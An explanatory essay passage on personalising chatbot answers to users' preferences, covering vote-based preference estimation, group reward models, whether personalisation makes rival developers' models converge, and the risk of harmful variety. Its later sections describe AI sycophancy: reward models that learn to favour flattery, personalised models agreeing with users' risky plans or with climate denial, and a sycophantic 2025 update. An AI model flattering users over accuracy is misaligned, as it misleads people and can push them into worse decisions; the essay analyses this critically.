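Finding a person's ideal point on a single trait takes far fewer votes than ranking 20 models for them. If they always pick the answer closer to their ideal, each pick shows which side of the midpoint between the two answers that ideal is on. Four well-chosen pairs would narrow it to a sixteenth of the trait's range. Real people are less consistent, and their tastes cover more than one trait, so a developer would need more picks.

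Gârbacea and colleagues trained a program on 97 Arena users to predict a person's scores for the 20 models from the topics they asked about and how they wrote, without using that person's votes. For 18 other users, its average error was lower than that of a forecast based on the average user, by 35% for Elo scores and 12% for Bradley-Terry scores. But the researchers also used those 18 people to choose the program's design, so it would probably be less accurate for new users. Some of the improvement might also come from predicting which models suit which tasks.

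Developers can also fit a reward model to one group's ratings. As described earlier, models trained on feedback from different groups of Americans differed slightly in emotional awareness and toxicity. A group's reward model averages its members' preferences, so it helps only if they have similar tastes. People with similar politics, for example, might disagree about whether answers should be warm or terse.

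### Does personalisation make developers' models differ?

Personalisation can give users different answers without making developers' models any less alike. Suppose one user wants answers at 0.2 for warmth, another wants 0.8, and both could use either developer's chatbot. If both chatbots match each user's preference, the two users get different answers from each other, but each user gets the same warmth from either chatbot.

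| | A's answers to the two users | B's answers to the two users | Gap between users | Gap between developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the same default | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Each uses a different default | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both personalise | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the table, the gap between users is how differently one chatbot treats them. When the developers' defaults differ, each user can find a suitable answer by choosing the right developer. When both developers personalise, they converge on the same range of answers, so either chatbot suits both users and neither developer gains new users by having a distinctive default.

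Caoui similarly treats ChatGPT's tone settings as separate products from one company. Because users choose these settings, a researcher who compared one user's terse ChatGPT with another user's warm Claude could mistake a difference between users for a difference between companies.

Real menus may not be identical. Caoui argues that training limits how far a setting can change a model, so two developers' "warm" options might still feel different. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI brought the older model back because many users still preferred its style. If a setting could have reproduced that style, OpenAI would have had less reason to bring back GPT-4o.

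Developers can also disagree about what to personalise, as Timoneda found with answers on abortion. If their policies continue to differ in this way, their models will remain distinct even if every developer lets users choose the tone.

### Variety that harms the user

Variety isn't valuable for its own sake. In Raghavan's word game, a wrong answer scored nothing, however original. Useful variety is harder to tell from harmful variety when users rate the harmful kind highly, because a developer who follows their ratings will supply it.

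Arena's voters seem to like encouragement. Caoui found that people preferred positive answers to neutral ones and strongly disliked negative ones. The draft gives "this is a terrible idea" as an example of negative language, but people sometimes need to hear that. A reward model could learn to give such answers low scores, even if nobody had asked for flattery.

Personalisation could expose some people to more flattery. Suppose 30% of users want answers at 0.9 on a scale from blunt to flattering and 70% want them at 0.4. If every developer chose the median, everyone would get answers at 0.4. With personal reward models, the 30% would get answers at 0.9, and the flattery might lead some of them to make worse decisions. But pooled ratings don't reliably prevent flattery, as OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 showed.

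Collina and colleagues assume that users can tell which provider helps them most, so their theorems don't remove this problem. A user who mistakes flattery for help will choose a provider that flatters them, and competition will then reward that provider. Having more providers to choose from would make a flattering one easier to find.

One response is to personalise only the traits on which people can reasonably differ. A developer could give accuracy the same weight for everyone and let each person choose how warm or playful the answers are. This would have worked for the interview tips, where the warm and neutral versions gave similar advice. The right approach is less clear when someone asks whether to quit their job for a risky business. An honest answer might seem cold to them, so a developer who promises warmth has to decide whether that includes agreeing with the plan.

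The same difficulty arises with politics. Two people who disagree about the death penalty might each prefer a chatbot that argues their side, without either being wrong about the facts. Someone who denies climate change might also prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, but agreeing would make it less accurate. Most of the systems Timoneda tested already made roughly this distinction.
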